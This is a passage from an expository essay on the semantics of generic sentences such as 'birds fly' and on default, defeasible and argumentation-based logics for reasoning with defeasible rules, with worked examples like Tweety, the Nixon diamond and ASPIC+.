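| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | Under 1% | True |
| Ducks are female | About half | False |
| Books are paperbacks | Over 80% | False |
| Supreme Court justices have even social security numbers | 100%, in the imagined case | False |

People's judgements are less clear-cut than the last column. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* cites an experiment in which adults had to accept or reject each sentence. They accepted sentences like "tigers have stripes" 96% of the time, sentences like "ducks lay eggs" 85% of the time, and sentences like "sharks attack people" 77% of the time. Roughly half of the people Tessler and Goodman asked agreed with "robins are female".

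### An unspoken operator

Linguists usually start from sentences that do have a word for how often. In "ravens are usually black", the word "usually" relates two conditions, being a raven and being black. The condition that selects the cases is the restrictor, and the condition that those cases have to meet is the scope. "Ravens are black" has the same two parts but no word to relate them, so most theorists suppose that it contains an unspoken one, which they call Gen:

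Gen x [Raven(x)] [Black(x)]

"Birds fly" is likewise Gen x [Bird(x)] [Flies(x)].

Some ambiguous sentences are evidence for the two slots. The linguist Greg Carlson considered "typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". It can mean that typhoons in general come from there, or that typhoons form there, though they may form elsewhere too. The first meaning has typhoons in the restrictor, and the second has situations in that part of the Pacific. Carlson had earlier proposed an operator that attaches to the predicate alone, but he gave it up because it could not produce the second meaning.

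Some sentences with a bare plural do not contain Gen. Two examples are "tigers are on the front lawn" and "dinosaurs are extinct". The second is about the kind as a whole, since no single dinosaur can be extinct.

The formula shows how the sentence is built, but not when it is true. Gen can't mean "all", because of penguins, or "most", because of mosquitoes. It can't mean "some" either, because "kangaroos have spots" sounds wrong even to someone who thinks a few kangaroos have them. Most theories of generics are proposals about what Gen means instead.

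### What would normally happen

One popular proposal is that generics describe what is normal. In the version by Nicholas Asher, Michael Morreau and Francis Jeffry Pelletier, "Ks are F" is true when every individual K would be F if things went as normally as possible for it in the relevant respect. In their possible-worlds terms, a dog that lost a leg in an accident has three legs in the actual world but four in the worlds where its life went more normally, so it is not a counterexample to "dogs have four legs".

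This proposal gives the right result in several cases where counting does not. The Supreme Court generic is false, because nothing about a normal judicial career makes a social security number even. In Delgrande's example, where someone holds down every living bird, "birds fly" is still true because the birds are not in normal circumstances. The proposal also explains why a generic supports a conclusion about an individual. If dogs have four legs, Fido has four legs in the most normal worlds, and it is reasonable to assume that the actual world is like them unless there is some sign that Fido is unusual.

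A penguin whose life goes perfectly still doesn't fly. For "birds fly" to be true, the relevant worlds must therefore be those normal for a penguin considered as a bird, and it is not obvious what those are. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* objects more generally that the proposal lacks an independent account of normality. The explanation is circular if we can only tell what a normal bird does by asking which generics about birds are true.

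"Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" and "ducks lay eggs" are direct counterexamples, because both are true even though it isn't normal for a mosquito to carry the virus or for a male duck to lay eggs. Pelletier and Asher reply that a generic can be about a subkind, so "ducks lay eggs" is about female ducks. But then "ducks are female" should also be true, since it could be about female ducks too, and so should "ducks don't lay eggs", since it could be about males. Asher and Pelletier later developed their account to deal with this problem.

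The experimental evidence on hidden restrictions is mixed. If people silently restrict "ducks lay eggs" to females, they should prefer generics about properties that all the females and none of the males have to generics about properties that half the members have regardless of sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone looked for this preference and did not find it. But when Tessler and Goodman asked people what percentage of robins lay eggs, some answered 100%, as if males did not count. Even if people do restrict some generics to a subkind, that does little to explain the one about mosquitoes. The only mosquitoes that normally carry the virus are infected ones, and if "infected mosquitoes" were an acceptable subkind, almost any generic with a single true instance could count as true.

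"Elephants live in Africa and Asia" is another difficult sentence. Bernhard Nickel, who also explains generics in terms of normality, used it against the view that a generic must be true of most members of a kind, since it can't be the case both that most elephants live in Africa and that most live in Asia. The sentence is just as much a problem for the simple normality condition, which seems to require that each elephant would live on both continents if all went well.

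### Comparing probabilities

Cohen kept probabilities and gave generics two ways to be true. Both use the probability that a member of the kind has the property, counting only members that have either the property or a relevant alternative to it. The alternatives to laying eggs are other ways of reproducing, such as bearing live young. Male ducks do none of these things, so they are excluded, and most of the remaining ducks lay eggs. The alternative to being female is being male, so every duck is counted, and the probability that a duck is female is about one half.

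On Cohen's absolute reading, the generic is true if the resulting probability is above one half. This makes "ducks lay eggs" true and "ducks are female" false without appealing to subkinds. On the relative reading, the generic is true if the probability is higher for this kind than for the relevant alternative kinds. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true on this reading because a mosquito is more likely than another insect to carry the virus.

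Cohen added a homogeneity condition to explain why "bees are sterile" sounds false even though most bees are sterile workers. It requires the probability condition to hold in every salient part of the kind, and the probability condition fails for queens. The homogeneity condition may also explain why "books are paperbacks" is false, if people divide books into types and some of those types are mostly hardbacks. But in experiments by Cimpian, Gelman and Brandone, adults readily accepted generics about properties found in only one salient part of a kind.

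The relative reading makes some generalisations true that sound wrong. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie points out that humans are more likely than other mammals to be autistic, yet "humans are autistic" does not sound true. Nickel imagines that most Dutch sailors are terrible but some are among the best in the world, and that the proportion this good is higher than in Germany or France. "Dutchmen are good sailors" then sounds false, but it passes Cohen's test.

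Leslie also gives an example in the other direction. Suppose that fleas carried the West Nile virus too, at a somewhat higher rate than mosquitoes, and that the flea population exploded. A random insect would then be more likely to carry the virus than a random mosquito, so on this account "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" would become false. But people could still catch the virus from mosquitoes, and the sentence seems as true as before.

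*Generics and Alternatives* proposes a version without a cutoff. A generic is assertable to the degree that the property is more common in the kind than in the alternatives:

assertability of "Gs are f" = P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

"Ducks are female" scores about zero, which seems right. The mosquito sentence scores below 0.01 even if no other insect carries the virus, so this simple formula explains why people don't call the sentence false but not why they accept it so readily.

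### Context, instinct and kinds

All these proposals give Gen a fixed meaning, but Rachel Sterken argues that its meaning changes with the situation, as that of "I" or "this" does. If parents tell a small child that cats are black, the sentence seems true only if all cats are black. If a teacher asks a class what colours cats come in and a pupil says "cats are black", it is enough that some cats are black. Sterken concludes that context sets which individuals count and how many of them must have the property. Both depend on what generalisation the speaker intends and whether a suitably idealised listener could recognise that intention.

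This flexibility fits the elephant examples well, but it is hard to limit. "Tigers don't have stripes" is false whatever the speaker has in mind. Without a further account of how intentions and context fix the meaning, the theory makes few definite predictions about which generics are true. Sterken also holds that people misjudge some sentences, including the one about mosquitoes and the West Nile virus.

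Leslie explains generics through psychology rather than quantities. She argues that they express the mind's basic, automatic way of generalising, which is already present in infants, while words such as "most" express a more demanding calculation. This would make it less surprising that no known language has a word for Gen. Adults who have heard "most spiders shed their skin" tend to remember it as "spiders shed their skin", but not the other way round. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015), in *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics*, found that preschoolers interpreted generics much as adults did, whereas even children aged 7 to 11 did not understand "most" as adults do.

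The way of generalising that Leslie describes depends on whether the property is characteristic, whether it is striking (especially whether it is dangerous), and whether the exceptions merely lack it or have a rival property instead. A characteristic property is of a sort that kinds of this type are expected to have, such as a way of moving or reproducing. If the exceptions merely lack a characteristic or striking property, the generalisation requires only that some members have it. If the property is neither characteristic nor striking, almost all members must have it.

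These conditions fit the puzzle cases well. Male ducks are exceptions to "ducks lay eggs" merely because they don't lay eggs, but they are exceptions to "ducks are female" because they are male instead. Uninfected mosquitoes merely lack a dangerous virus. Hardbacks have a different binding, being a paperback is neither characteristic nor striking, and the 80% of books that are paperbacks are not almost all books.

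Critics can question whether strikingness itself affects which generalisations people accept. In an experiment on invented animals by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, people accepted "lorches have dangerous feathers" more readily than "lorches have purple feathers" when only a minority, such as 30%, had the feathers, which seems to support Leslie. But Tessler and Goodman found in pilot work that describing a property as dangerous also changes people's beliefs about how common it is among other kinds. Danger may therefore affect acceptance only by making the property seem rare among other kinds, and a theory based on probabilities can allow for that.

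Leslie's view also differs from the idea that generics simply report stereotypes. If they did, a widespread false belief that snakes are slimy would make "snakes are slimy" true. In *Generic Cognition*, Almotahari combines Leslie's approach with Sterken's, arguing that automatic thinking is itself a source of context sensitivity.

David Liebesman rejects Gen. On his view, "tigers have stripes" attributes stripes to the kind, just as "dinosaurs are extinct" attributes extinction to a kind. This is the simplest analysis available, since it needs no silent word, and it explains why a generic is a poor answer to "how many?"

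"Cats lick themselves" is a problem for Liebesman's analysis. If the sentence is about the kind, it means that the kind licks itself, whereas people understand it to mean that each cat licks its own body. Cohen suggests a compromise, in which generics always begin as statements about kinds and listeners often reinterpret them with Gen. A larger difficulty is that Liebesman's analysis leaves most of the puzzle unsolved, because it doesn't explain when a kind counts as striped. Carlson, who once held a similar view, thought this was no more a question for semantics than whether John is red. He may be right about semantics, but someone who wants to know what to expect of the next tiger still needs an answer.

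### A threshold that the listener has to guess

Tessler and Goodman return to the simplest idea, that "Ks are F" is true when the prevalence of F among Ks is above a threshold, but they don't fix the threshold. "Tall" works in a similar way. A tall person is shorter than a short building, and nobody has a fixed height in mind for either. In their model, the listener doesn't know the threshold and uses existing beliefs about the property to work out a likely prevalence.

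Write p for the prevalence and θ for the threshold. The listener's belief after hearing the generic is

L(p, θ | "Ks are F") ∝ [p > θ] · P(θ) · P(p)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The bracket equals 1 if p is above θ and 0 if it isn't. P(θ) gives every threshold the same probability. P(p), the prevalence prior, is what the listener believed about p before hearing the sentence, and it reflects how common the property is in other kinds. The prevalence of laying eggs is 0% in many kinds of animal and near 50% in many others, while the prevalence of being female is near 50% in nearly every kind.

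We can remove the threshold by averaging over it. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a prevalence of 0.5 is above half of them and a prevalence of 0.1 is above a tenth of them. In general, a prevalence of p is above a fraction p of the thresholds, so

L(p | "Ks are F") = p · P(p) / m

where m is the average prevalence across kinds, according to the prior. In other words, the listener multiplies the prior weight of each possible prevalence by that prevalence and rescales the results to add up to 1.

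In an invented example, someone who has never heard of lorches learns that they have spots, and someone else learns that they carry malaria.

| Property | Possible prevalence | Prior belief | Prior × prevalence | Belief after the generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has spots | 0% | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Has spots | 50% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Has spots | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Carries malaria | 0% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
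| Carries malaria | 2% | 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.375 |
| Carries malaria | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.625 |

The expected share rises from 25% to 90% for spots and from 0.8% to 7% for malaria. The two sentences have the same form and rule of interpretation, and neither listener knew anything about lorches, so the whole difference comes from what they believed about spots and malaria.

To model whether people accept a generic, Tessler and Goodman imagine a speaker who knows the prevalence and either utters the generic or stays silent. A silent speaker leaves the listener with the prior. The speaker prefers whichever option gives more weight to the true prevalence, and a number λ controls how strongly. With the formula above, the prior weight P(p) cancels, and the probability of accepting the generic is

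p^λ / (p^λ + m^λ)

The result depends only on the ratio of p to m. About 50% of robins are female, and so are about 50% of other animals, so the result is one half, in line with people's divided judgements. If the average for laying eggs is 20%, the prevalence among robins is two and a half times the average, and the result is about 0.91 with λ at 2.47, the value Tessler and Goodman estimated from their data. For malaria, a prevalence of 10% against an average of 0.8% gives almost 1. "Sharks don't eat people" is true of about 95% of sharks, but almost no animals eat people, so the prevalence among sharks is slightly below average, and the result in Tessler and Goodman's simulation is about 0.4.

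The ratio is above one half exactly when the kind is above average. This is close to Cohen's relative reading, and Tessler and Goodman say they treat all generics as relative. The mosquitoes get a high score because the model uses a ratio, whereas *Generics and Alternatives* uses a difference. The model averages over kinds rather than individual insects, so a large increase in the number of fleas need not affect the average.

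### How well the model fits

Tessler and Goodman tested the model on 30 generics about animals. About 100 people agreed or disagreed with each sentence. Another 57 people estimated what percentage of various animals had each property, including animals they came up with themselves. These estimates supplied the priors and the prevalence for each kind. The table gives the share of the variation in acceptance that each method explained.

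| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | 51% |
| Prevalence, plus how strongly the property points to the kind | 73% |
| Same model with the best single threshold | 93% |
| Model with an uncertain threshold | 99.8% |

The fixed-threshold version does well overall but gives only three results, in effect true, false and neither. It gives "tigers eat people" and "peacocks have beautiful feathers" the same score, 0.90, although 69% of people accepted the first and 99% accepted the second.

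The 99.8% fit calls for some caution, because Tessler and Goodman estimated the priors, the prevalences and λ together with the acceptance data. This could have skewed the estimates of people's beliefs about animals to match their verdicts, but the estimates hardly changed when the verdicts were left out. Tessler and Goodman also ran an experiment on habits, where they could set the frequency themselves. Participants read, for example, that Bill had smoked cigarettes three times in the past month, and then judged "Bill smokes cigarettes". Three times in a year was enough for "climbs mountains" but not for "runs". Across 93 such items, frequency alone explained only about a third of the variation in judgements.

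It is less clear how far the result extends beyond animals. "Books are paperbacks" sounds false, but the model's score for it depends on what books are compared with. If the listener compares them with things that are rarely or never paperbacks, books are far above average and the score is high. Leslie's example of autism raises a similar problem, because a property that is rare in humans but rarer still in other mammals also gets a high ratio. To avoid these results, the model needs an independent way to choose the comparison kinds, or a further condition.

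The Supreme Court and Antarctica examples require a change in what p stands for. Tessler and Goodman treat it as the listener's or speaker's expectation about a future instance, rather than a count of past ones. Nobody thinks the Court selects people for even numbers, so the probability that the next justice has one is about one half, as in any profession. Mary will probably handle any letter that arrives from Antarctica, so p is high. This seems right, but it means that beliefs about causes, roles and rules largely determine p before the formula applies. It also brings the model closer to the normality view, because what people expect of a new case often depends on what they consider normal.

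The model can also handle the elephant example. A listener who has heard only "elephants live in Africa" concludes that most or all of them do. On hearing "and Asia", the listener replaces this with the weaker conclusion that some live on each continent, because few elephants live on both. This is a simple case of nonmonotonic reasoning, since new information leads the listener to withdraw a conclusion. Tessler and Goodman simulated this but left the experiment for later work.

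### Easy to accept, strong in effect

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) told some people that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of an invented species had a property, such as purple feathers, and asked whether the generic was true. Other people heard only the generic and estimated the share. Those who heard "lorches have purple feathers" estimated about 95%, but people accepted the same kind of sentence at much lower shares, sometimes as low as 10%. Brandone and colleagues put the average share at which people accepted the generics at about 65%. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, call this mismatch an inferential asymmetry and think it may help explain how stereotypes spread.

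This gap did not appear with "Most lorches have purple feathers". People took the sentence to imply that about 80% of lorches had purple feathers, and the share at which they accepted it was also about 80%. Brandone and colleagues found the gap for generics in preschoolers too. They used pictures of six animals, of which none, two, four or all six had the feature.

As a result, a generic can exaggerate the evidence for it without anyone lying. Suppose a naturalist finds purple feathers on 30% of lorches and reports that lorches have purple feathers. Many people would accept this report on that evidence, but a reader who trusts it will expect nearly every lorch to have purple feathers. Brandone and colleagues worry about sentences such as "boys are good at sports", which people may accept on thin evidence and then apply to almost every boy.

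If Tessler and Goodman are right, we should expect this gap. In the spots example, a speaker is more likely than not to accept the generic once the share exceeds the 25% average, but a listener who hears it expects 90%. The figures differ because the speaker judges whether the sentence would improve the listener's beliefs, while the listener works out which kinds would make it worth saying. The size of the gap depends on the property. In the malaria example, the listener expects only 7%, so it would be wrong to apply the 95% from the experiments to every generic.

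So the truth of a generic does not determine what share of the kind has the property. A generic can be true when under 1% of the kind has the property and false when every member does. To estimate from "lorches have spots" how many lorches have them, a reasoner needs to know how spots are distributed among other animals and which animals are relevant. Judging whether a particular lorch has spots takes another step, and how people make it is a separate question.

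With invented words, even this background is missing. If the premise is "wugs are daxy" and every possible share of daxy wugs was equally likely beforehand, the formula raises the expected share from one half to two thirds and gives a probability of three quarters that most wugs are daxy. Both figures depend on the assumption of equally likely shares, which "wugs are daxy" does not support. They are far too high if being daxy is like carrying malaria.

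## Reading the sentence as a rule that can be defeated

A listener can use the sentence "wugs are daxy" even if they can't estimate how many wugs are daxy. They can expect a wug they meet to be daxy, and drop that expectation if they find evidence against it. On this reading, the generalisation is a rule for drawing conclusions.

People have to act without complete information most of the time. *A tutorial on default reasoning* (Antoniou, 1998) describes an emergency doctor who must guess at the cause of the symptoms because waiting for every test would be dangerous. It also describes a lecturer who usually goes to work by bus. He has no figures on how often strikes, ice or other obstacles stop the buses, but he plans to take the bus anyway and changes the plan when he reads a strike notice at the stop.

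Some rules don't rest on frequencies, and restating them as proportions would misstate the reasons for following them. Courts presume that an accused person is innocent, and would have reason to do so even if 90% of the people who came to trial were guilty. Antoniou explains that the opposite presumption could lead to disaster. Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default*, observes that a traveller who finds no direct flight from Vancouver to New York in an airline's schedule concludes that the airline has none. This is safe because airlines list all the flights they run and leave out the far more numerous ones they don't.

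### Default logic

Reiter, a computer scientist, found the same pattern in many artificial intelligence programs: "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume..." Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, turned the pattern into a formal system, default logic. A problem in default logic consists of a set of facts and a set of defaults. Each default has three parts:

φ : ψ / χ

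The prerequisite φ must already be among the reasoner's beliefs. The justification ψ is a consistency check, which the default passes if the reasoner's beliefs do not imply that ψ is false. The conclusion χ is what the reasoner may then add. "Birds fly" becomes

Bird(x) : Flies(x) / Flies(x)

In words, if x is a bird and it is consistent to assume that x flies, we conclude that x flies. Logicians call a default "normal" when its justification and conclusion are the same, as they are here.

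The consistency check replaces the list of exceptions, since it requires only that the reasoner has no proof that Tweety does not fly.

An extension is a set of beliefs that a reasoner can reach by applying defaults until no more apply. Reiter's original definition is circular, because it tests the justifications against the finished extension, which the reasoner does not yet have. Antoniou gives an equivalent step-by-step method that keeps two lists. "In" holds the reasoner's beliefs and everything that follows from them by deduction. "Out" holds statements that must never enter In, because the reasoner has assumed they are not true.

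Suppose the facts are that Tweety is a bird and that all penguins are birds, and the defaults are "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly".

1. Put the facts and their deductive consequences in In. Leave Out empty.
2. Try the bird default. "Tweety is a bird" is in In and "Tweety does not fly" is not, so the default applies. Add "Tweety flies" to In and "Tweety does not fly" to Out.
3. Try the penguin default. "Tweety is a penguin" is not in In, so the default does not apply.
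4. Nothing else applies, and no statement is on both lists, so In is an extension.

There is no other extension, so the conclusion is that Tweety flies.

With normal defaults the Out list never rules out a line of reasoning, but with other defaults it can. In one of Antoniou's examples, it is a Sunday in the holidays. On Sundays I go fishing, provided I may assume that I don't wake up late. In the holidays I wake up late, if that is consistent with everything else. If I apply the fishing default first, the holiday default then adds "I wake up late", which contradicts the assumption behind the fishing default. That line of reasoning fails, and the only extension is the one in which I wake up late and draw no conclusion about fishing.

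Some sets of defaults have no extension. For example, a default that concludes "not p" whenever p is consistent with the beliefs removes its own justification when applied. Reiter proved that an extension always exists if all the defaults are normal.

### Tweety the penguin

If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the prerequisites of both defaults are met, and the result depends on which one the reasoner tries first. If it starts with the bird default, "Tweety flies" goes into In, and the penguin default then fails its consistency check. If it starts with the penguin default, "Tweety does not fly" goes into In, and the bird default fails instead. So there are two extensions, and plain default logic cannot prefer the sensible one, in which Tweety does not fly. In his earlier paper, Reiter had called theories whose conclusions depend on the order of the steps "clearly unacceptable". Default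 logic allows them and counts each outcome as a separate extension.

If "no penguin flies" were among the facts, the bird default would fail its consistency check from the start. With two defaults, people expect the rule about a subclass to override the rule about the wider class, a principle called specificity. Default logic does not apply this principle automatically, even though "all penguins are birds" is among the facts.

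One remedy is to write the exception into the consistency check:

Bird(x) : Flies(x) ∧ ¬Penguin(x) / Flies(x)

This default does not apply to a known penguin, but it still applies to a bird the reasoner knows nothing else about. However, someone has to rewrite it for ostriches, kiwis and every other flightless kind that has a default of its own. It is also no longer a normal default, so Reiter's guarantee that an extension exists does not cover it.

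The other remedy is to rank the defaults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by John Horty in which a problem consists of facts, defaults and a priority order. If the penguin default has priority over the bird default, the only extension left is the one in which Tweety does not fly. The defaults do not change, and if there is another default that birds have wings, Tweety the penguin still has wings.

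A ranking helps only when rules conflict. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, warned that defaults which look harmless one at a time can lead to bad conclusions together. In an example from Antoniou's tutorial, high school dropouts are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and Bill is a high school dropout. Together, the two normal defaults lead to the conclusion that Bill is employed, which is doubtful because dropouts are hardly typical adults in this respect. The defaults don't conflict, so ranking them changes nothing. Whoever writes the rules has to add either a condition to the employment default or a new default about dropouts and work.

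Default logic can also produce odd results because it checks each assumption for consistency separately. In an example that Antoniou credits to David Poole, a robot presumes that an arm is usable if it can consistently assume that the arm is not broken. The robot's facts include that one of its two arms is broken, but not which one. Each arm passes the check on its own, so the robot concludes that both are usable. A variant called constrained default logic requires all the assumptions to be consistent together, and so gives two extensions with one usable arm each. But separate checks suit a traveller who packs a sweater in case the weather is bad and a swimsuit in case it is good, since the two assumptions contradict each other. Antoniou concludes that no version is the correct one, and that the choice depends on the problem.

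### Nixon, Quaker and Republican

Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans are typically not. This is the Nixon diamond, named for the shape of its diagram, in which one path runs from Nixon through "Quaker" and another through "Republican", and the two meet at "pacifist". Neither group is a subclass of the other, so specificity does not settle whether to conclude that Nixon was a pacifist.

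There are again two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, and so reaches no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one extension, so "Nixon is a pacifist" and "Nixon is not a pacifist" are both acceptable, although no extension contains both.

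Credulous reasoning is a way of surveying the options. Antoniou recommends it to a lawyer who is preparing a case and wants to know whether there is a tenable argument for a claim. He recommends sceptical reasoning to someone who must give definite advice about whether a regulation applies. In medical diagnosis, each extension can stand for one possible diagnosis. When the question is what to believe about Nixon, the sceptical answer is easier to defend, because the premises favour neither side. But like the interval from 0 to 1 that Kyburg's system gives for Fred's risk of heart disease, it gives little help to anyone who has to act. Sceptics disagree about whether to accept a conclusion that all the extensions support for different reasons.

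### Defeasible logic

The number of extensions can grow very quickly. Twenty people in Nixon's position, each with two possible outcomes, give 2²⁰ extensions, or more than a million. Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute began to develop in the 1980s, avoids extensions altogether and builds a single set of conclusions. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, illustrates its five ingredients with birds:

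| Ingredient | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Ethel is an emu | Holds for certain |
| Strict rule | Emus are birds | Gives a certain conclusion from certain premises |
| Defeasible rule | Birds fly | Supports a conclusion that other rules may block |
| Defeater | A heavy animal might not fly | Blocks "flies" but does not support "does not fly" |
| Priority | The rule that birds with broken wings don't fly outranks "birds fly" | Decides between rules with opposite conclusions |

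Whatever follows from facts and strict rules alone is certain. To establish any other conclusion by default, the reasoner must do three things:

1. Find a strict or defeasible rule for the conclusion and show that all its conditions hold, at least by default.
2. Show that facts and strict rules do not prove the opposite.
3. Answer every rule for the opposite, including defeaters. The reasoner can do this by showing that one of the rule's conditions is unprovable, or by finding an applicable rule for the conclusion that has priority over it.

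Suppose that Tweety is a bird, Ethel is an emu, and Ethel is heavy by default. The rule "birds fly" supports the conclusion that Tweety flies. The rule about broken wings and the defeater about weight could each block that conclusion, but no rule or fact could show that Tweety has a broken wing or is heavy, so the reasoner concludes that Tweety flies. Ethel is a bird by the strict rule, so "birds fly" supports her flying too. But the defeater applies to her and no rule has priority over it, so the reasoner can't conclude that she flies. The reasoner also can't conclude that she doesn't fly, because a defeater supports no conclusion and there is no evidence that her wing is broken.

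Default logic and defeasible logic also handle conflicts differently. In default logic, the reasoner may apply either of two conflicting defaults, and each choice leads to an extension. In defeasible logic, as Maher explains, each rule blocks the other unless one has priority. The Nixon diamond therefore gives no conclusion about whether Nixon is a pacifist. There is also no conclusion about whether Tweety the penguin flies until someone gives the penguin rule priority over the bird rule.

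Rules for the same conclusion can defeat opposing rules as a team. Maher's example is the platypus. Being a monotreme and having fur are each reasons to think it is a mammal, while laying eggs and having a bill are each reasons to think it isn't. The monotreme rule outranks only the egg rule, and the fur rule outranks only the bill rule. Together they defeat both opposing rules, so the platypus is a mammal. In variants without team defeat, a single rule must outrank every opposing rule, so nothing follows about whether the platypus is a mammal.

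Maher proved that a program with suitable bookkeeping can find all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. The program repeatedly simplifies the rules by removing conditions it has proved and discarding any rule that needs a condition it has shown to be unprovable. In default logic, deciding what holds in every extension is co-NP-hard even with rules simpler than those of defeasible logic, so all known methods take exponential time on some problems.

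The linear result applies to ground rules, which contain names instead of variables. This restriction hardly matters for a puzzle about a few named birds. Maher's five rules about birds become nine ground rules when the only individuals are Tweety and Ethel. But a rule with three variables becomes a billion ground rules when there are 1,000 individuals. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) also finds, for a related logic, that inference is linear for ground rules and exponential for rules in general.

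A program that uses this logic to check answers must also distinguish "unprovable" from "not proved". If the only rule about p is "if p, then p", p cannot be proved, but Maher's version cannot show that p is unprovable because it does not detect loops. *A Flexible Framework for Defeasible Logics*, by Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, describes a version that can show this.

### How far doubt should spread

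Suppose that one piece of evidence indicates that a defendant was responsible for a crime, and another, equally reliable, indicates that he wasn't. The law presumes that he is not guilty, but a rule that responsible people are guilty has priority over that presumption. What should the verdict be?

*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (Governatori and Maher, 2017) uses this case to explain a choice that every defeasible logic has to make. The defendant's responsibility is ambiguous because both sides have support and no priority decides between them. In an ambiguity-blocking logic, the reasoner cannot prove that he was responsible, so the rule about responsible people does not apply. Nothing then opposes the presumption, and the reasoner concludes that he is not guilty. In an ambiguity-propagating logic, the ambiguity about responsibility carries over to guilt, and the reasoner draws no conclusion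 about either.

The technical difference is small. Blocking dismisses an opposing rule if one of its conditions is unprovable. Propagation dismisses the rule only if one of its conditions has no undefeated support at all, and here one piece of evidence does support responsibility. Sceptical default logic also propagates the doubt in this case, because the defendant is guilty in one extension and not guilty in the other.

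Governatori and Maher ask whether anyone has shown beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is innocent, even though "not guilty" may seem the obvious verdict. To show the problem, they add a rule that people the court finds innocent receive compensation. This rule has priority over a rule that people normally receive none.

| Question | Blocking throughout | Propagating throughout | Propagating for guilt, blocking for compensation |
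|---|---|---|---|
| Was he responsible? | No conclusion | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Is he guilty? | No | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Does he receive compensation? | Yes | No conclusion | No |

Blocking ambiguity throughout means compensating a man whom nobody has cleared, while propagating it throughout leaves the court unable to decide whether to compensate him. Governatori and Maher prefer the mixture in the last column, and their logic lets whoever writes a rule set a standard of proof for each condition.

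Propagation is the more cautious choice. Antoniou and Billington's group proved that, in their versions, everything provable with propagation is also provable with blocking, but not the reverse. Antoniou and colleagues suggest propagation where a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. That is sensible advice for designing a legal system, but it doesn't help determine which answer is correct in a puzzle with no stated consequences.

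### Arguments and counterarguments

The systems described so far return conclusions. Structured argumentation also records the arguments for them, so we can see exactly where two lines of reasoning conflict. ASPIC+, a well-known framework for this, grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013) introduce it in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* with a story about a man called John.

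We believe that John was in Holland Park this morning, and therefore in London. Then Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time. If "John was in Holland Park" is simply a premise of ours, Jan's testimony attacks that premise, which ASPIC+ calls undermining. If we instead believe it because we saw John there and our senses are usually accurate, Jan's testimony attacks the conclusion of a defeasible step, which is called rebutting. Finally, we learn that the police suspect John of a robbery in the park, and that Jan is his friend. This attacks the step from Jan's testimony to its truth, because the rule that witnesses usually speak the truth does not apply to witnesses with a reason to lie. An attack on a rule's applicability is called undercutting, and in this case it provides no evidence that John wasn't in Amsterdam.

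The step from Holland Park to London is strict, so nobody can attack it. Anyone who thinks that John was not in London must dispute an earlier part of the argument. ASPIC+ also rules out attacks on premises that are axioms, but allows them on ordinary premises.

Undermining and rebutting attacks fail if the argument under attack is stronger at the point of conflict, while undercutting attacks succeed regardless of strength. ASPIC+ calls a successful attack a defeat. It then uses a method by Phan Minh Dung that depends only on which arguments defeat which. A set of arguments is acceptable if no member defeats another and the set defeats every outside argument that defeats one of its members. Jan's testimony may defeat the argument from what we saw ourselves, but the point about his friendship with John defeats the testimony, so our original argument stands. When there is more than one largest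 acceptable set, we again have to choose between sceptical and credulous reasoning.

A ranking of rules does not by itself determine which of two arguments is stronger, since an argument may use several rules. Modgil and Prakken discuss two ways to derive a ranking of arguments from a ranking of rules. The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rules in the two arguments, and looks at the premises only if neither argument has any defeasible rules. The weakest-link principle compares the weakest parts of each argument, both rules and ordinary premises, wherever they occur.

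They can pick different winners. Suppose that someone is snoring in a university library, and that the person is a professor. There are three rules, from weakest to strongest:

- People who snore are misbehaving.
- Professors may not be denied access to the library.
- People who misbehave may be denied access.

The argument for denying access goes from snoring to misbehaviour to denial. The argument against goes directly from being a professor to having access. Under the last-link principle, we compare the rule about misbehaviour with the rule about professors. The misbehaviour rule is stronger, so the library may deny the professor access. Under the weakest-link principle, the argument for denial is only as strong as the rule about snoring, which is weaker than the rule about professors. If the premise about snoring is also less certain than the premise about being a professor, the professor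 gets access.

Modgil and Prakken report that some theorists favour the last-link answer here, because the real conflict is between the two regulations about access, and the rule about snoring only settles whether one of them applies. They then give an example with the same form and ranking but a different subject. Someone was born in Scotland, people born in Scotland are typically Scottish, and Scottish people typically like whisky, but this person loves fitness, and fitness lovers typically don't like whisky. Now the weakest-link answer, that the person doesn't like whisky, seems better, because any doubt about whether the person is Scottish weakens the whole argument that they like whisky. Modgil and Prakken suggest that last-link suits legal and other normative rules, while weakest-link suits generalisations about matters of fact.

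Prioritised default logic has a similar dispute. Suppose that A supports B weakly, B supports C strongly, and A supports "not C" with intermediate strength. A reasoner who always applies the strongest available rule accepts "not C" before reaching B, and then can't accept C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brewka and Eiter instead favour concluding C, while Delgrande and Schaub regard the rules as incoherent. So even a complete ranking of the rules may not determine an answer. If the words are invented, as in "wugs are daxy", a reader can't tell whether the rules are regulations or generalisations about facts, so can't use Modgil and Prakken's advice.

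### Where the priorities come from

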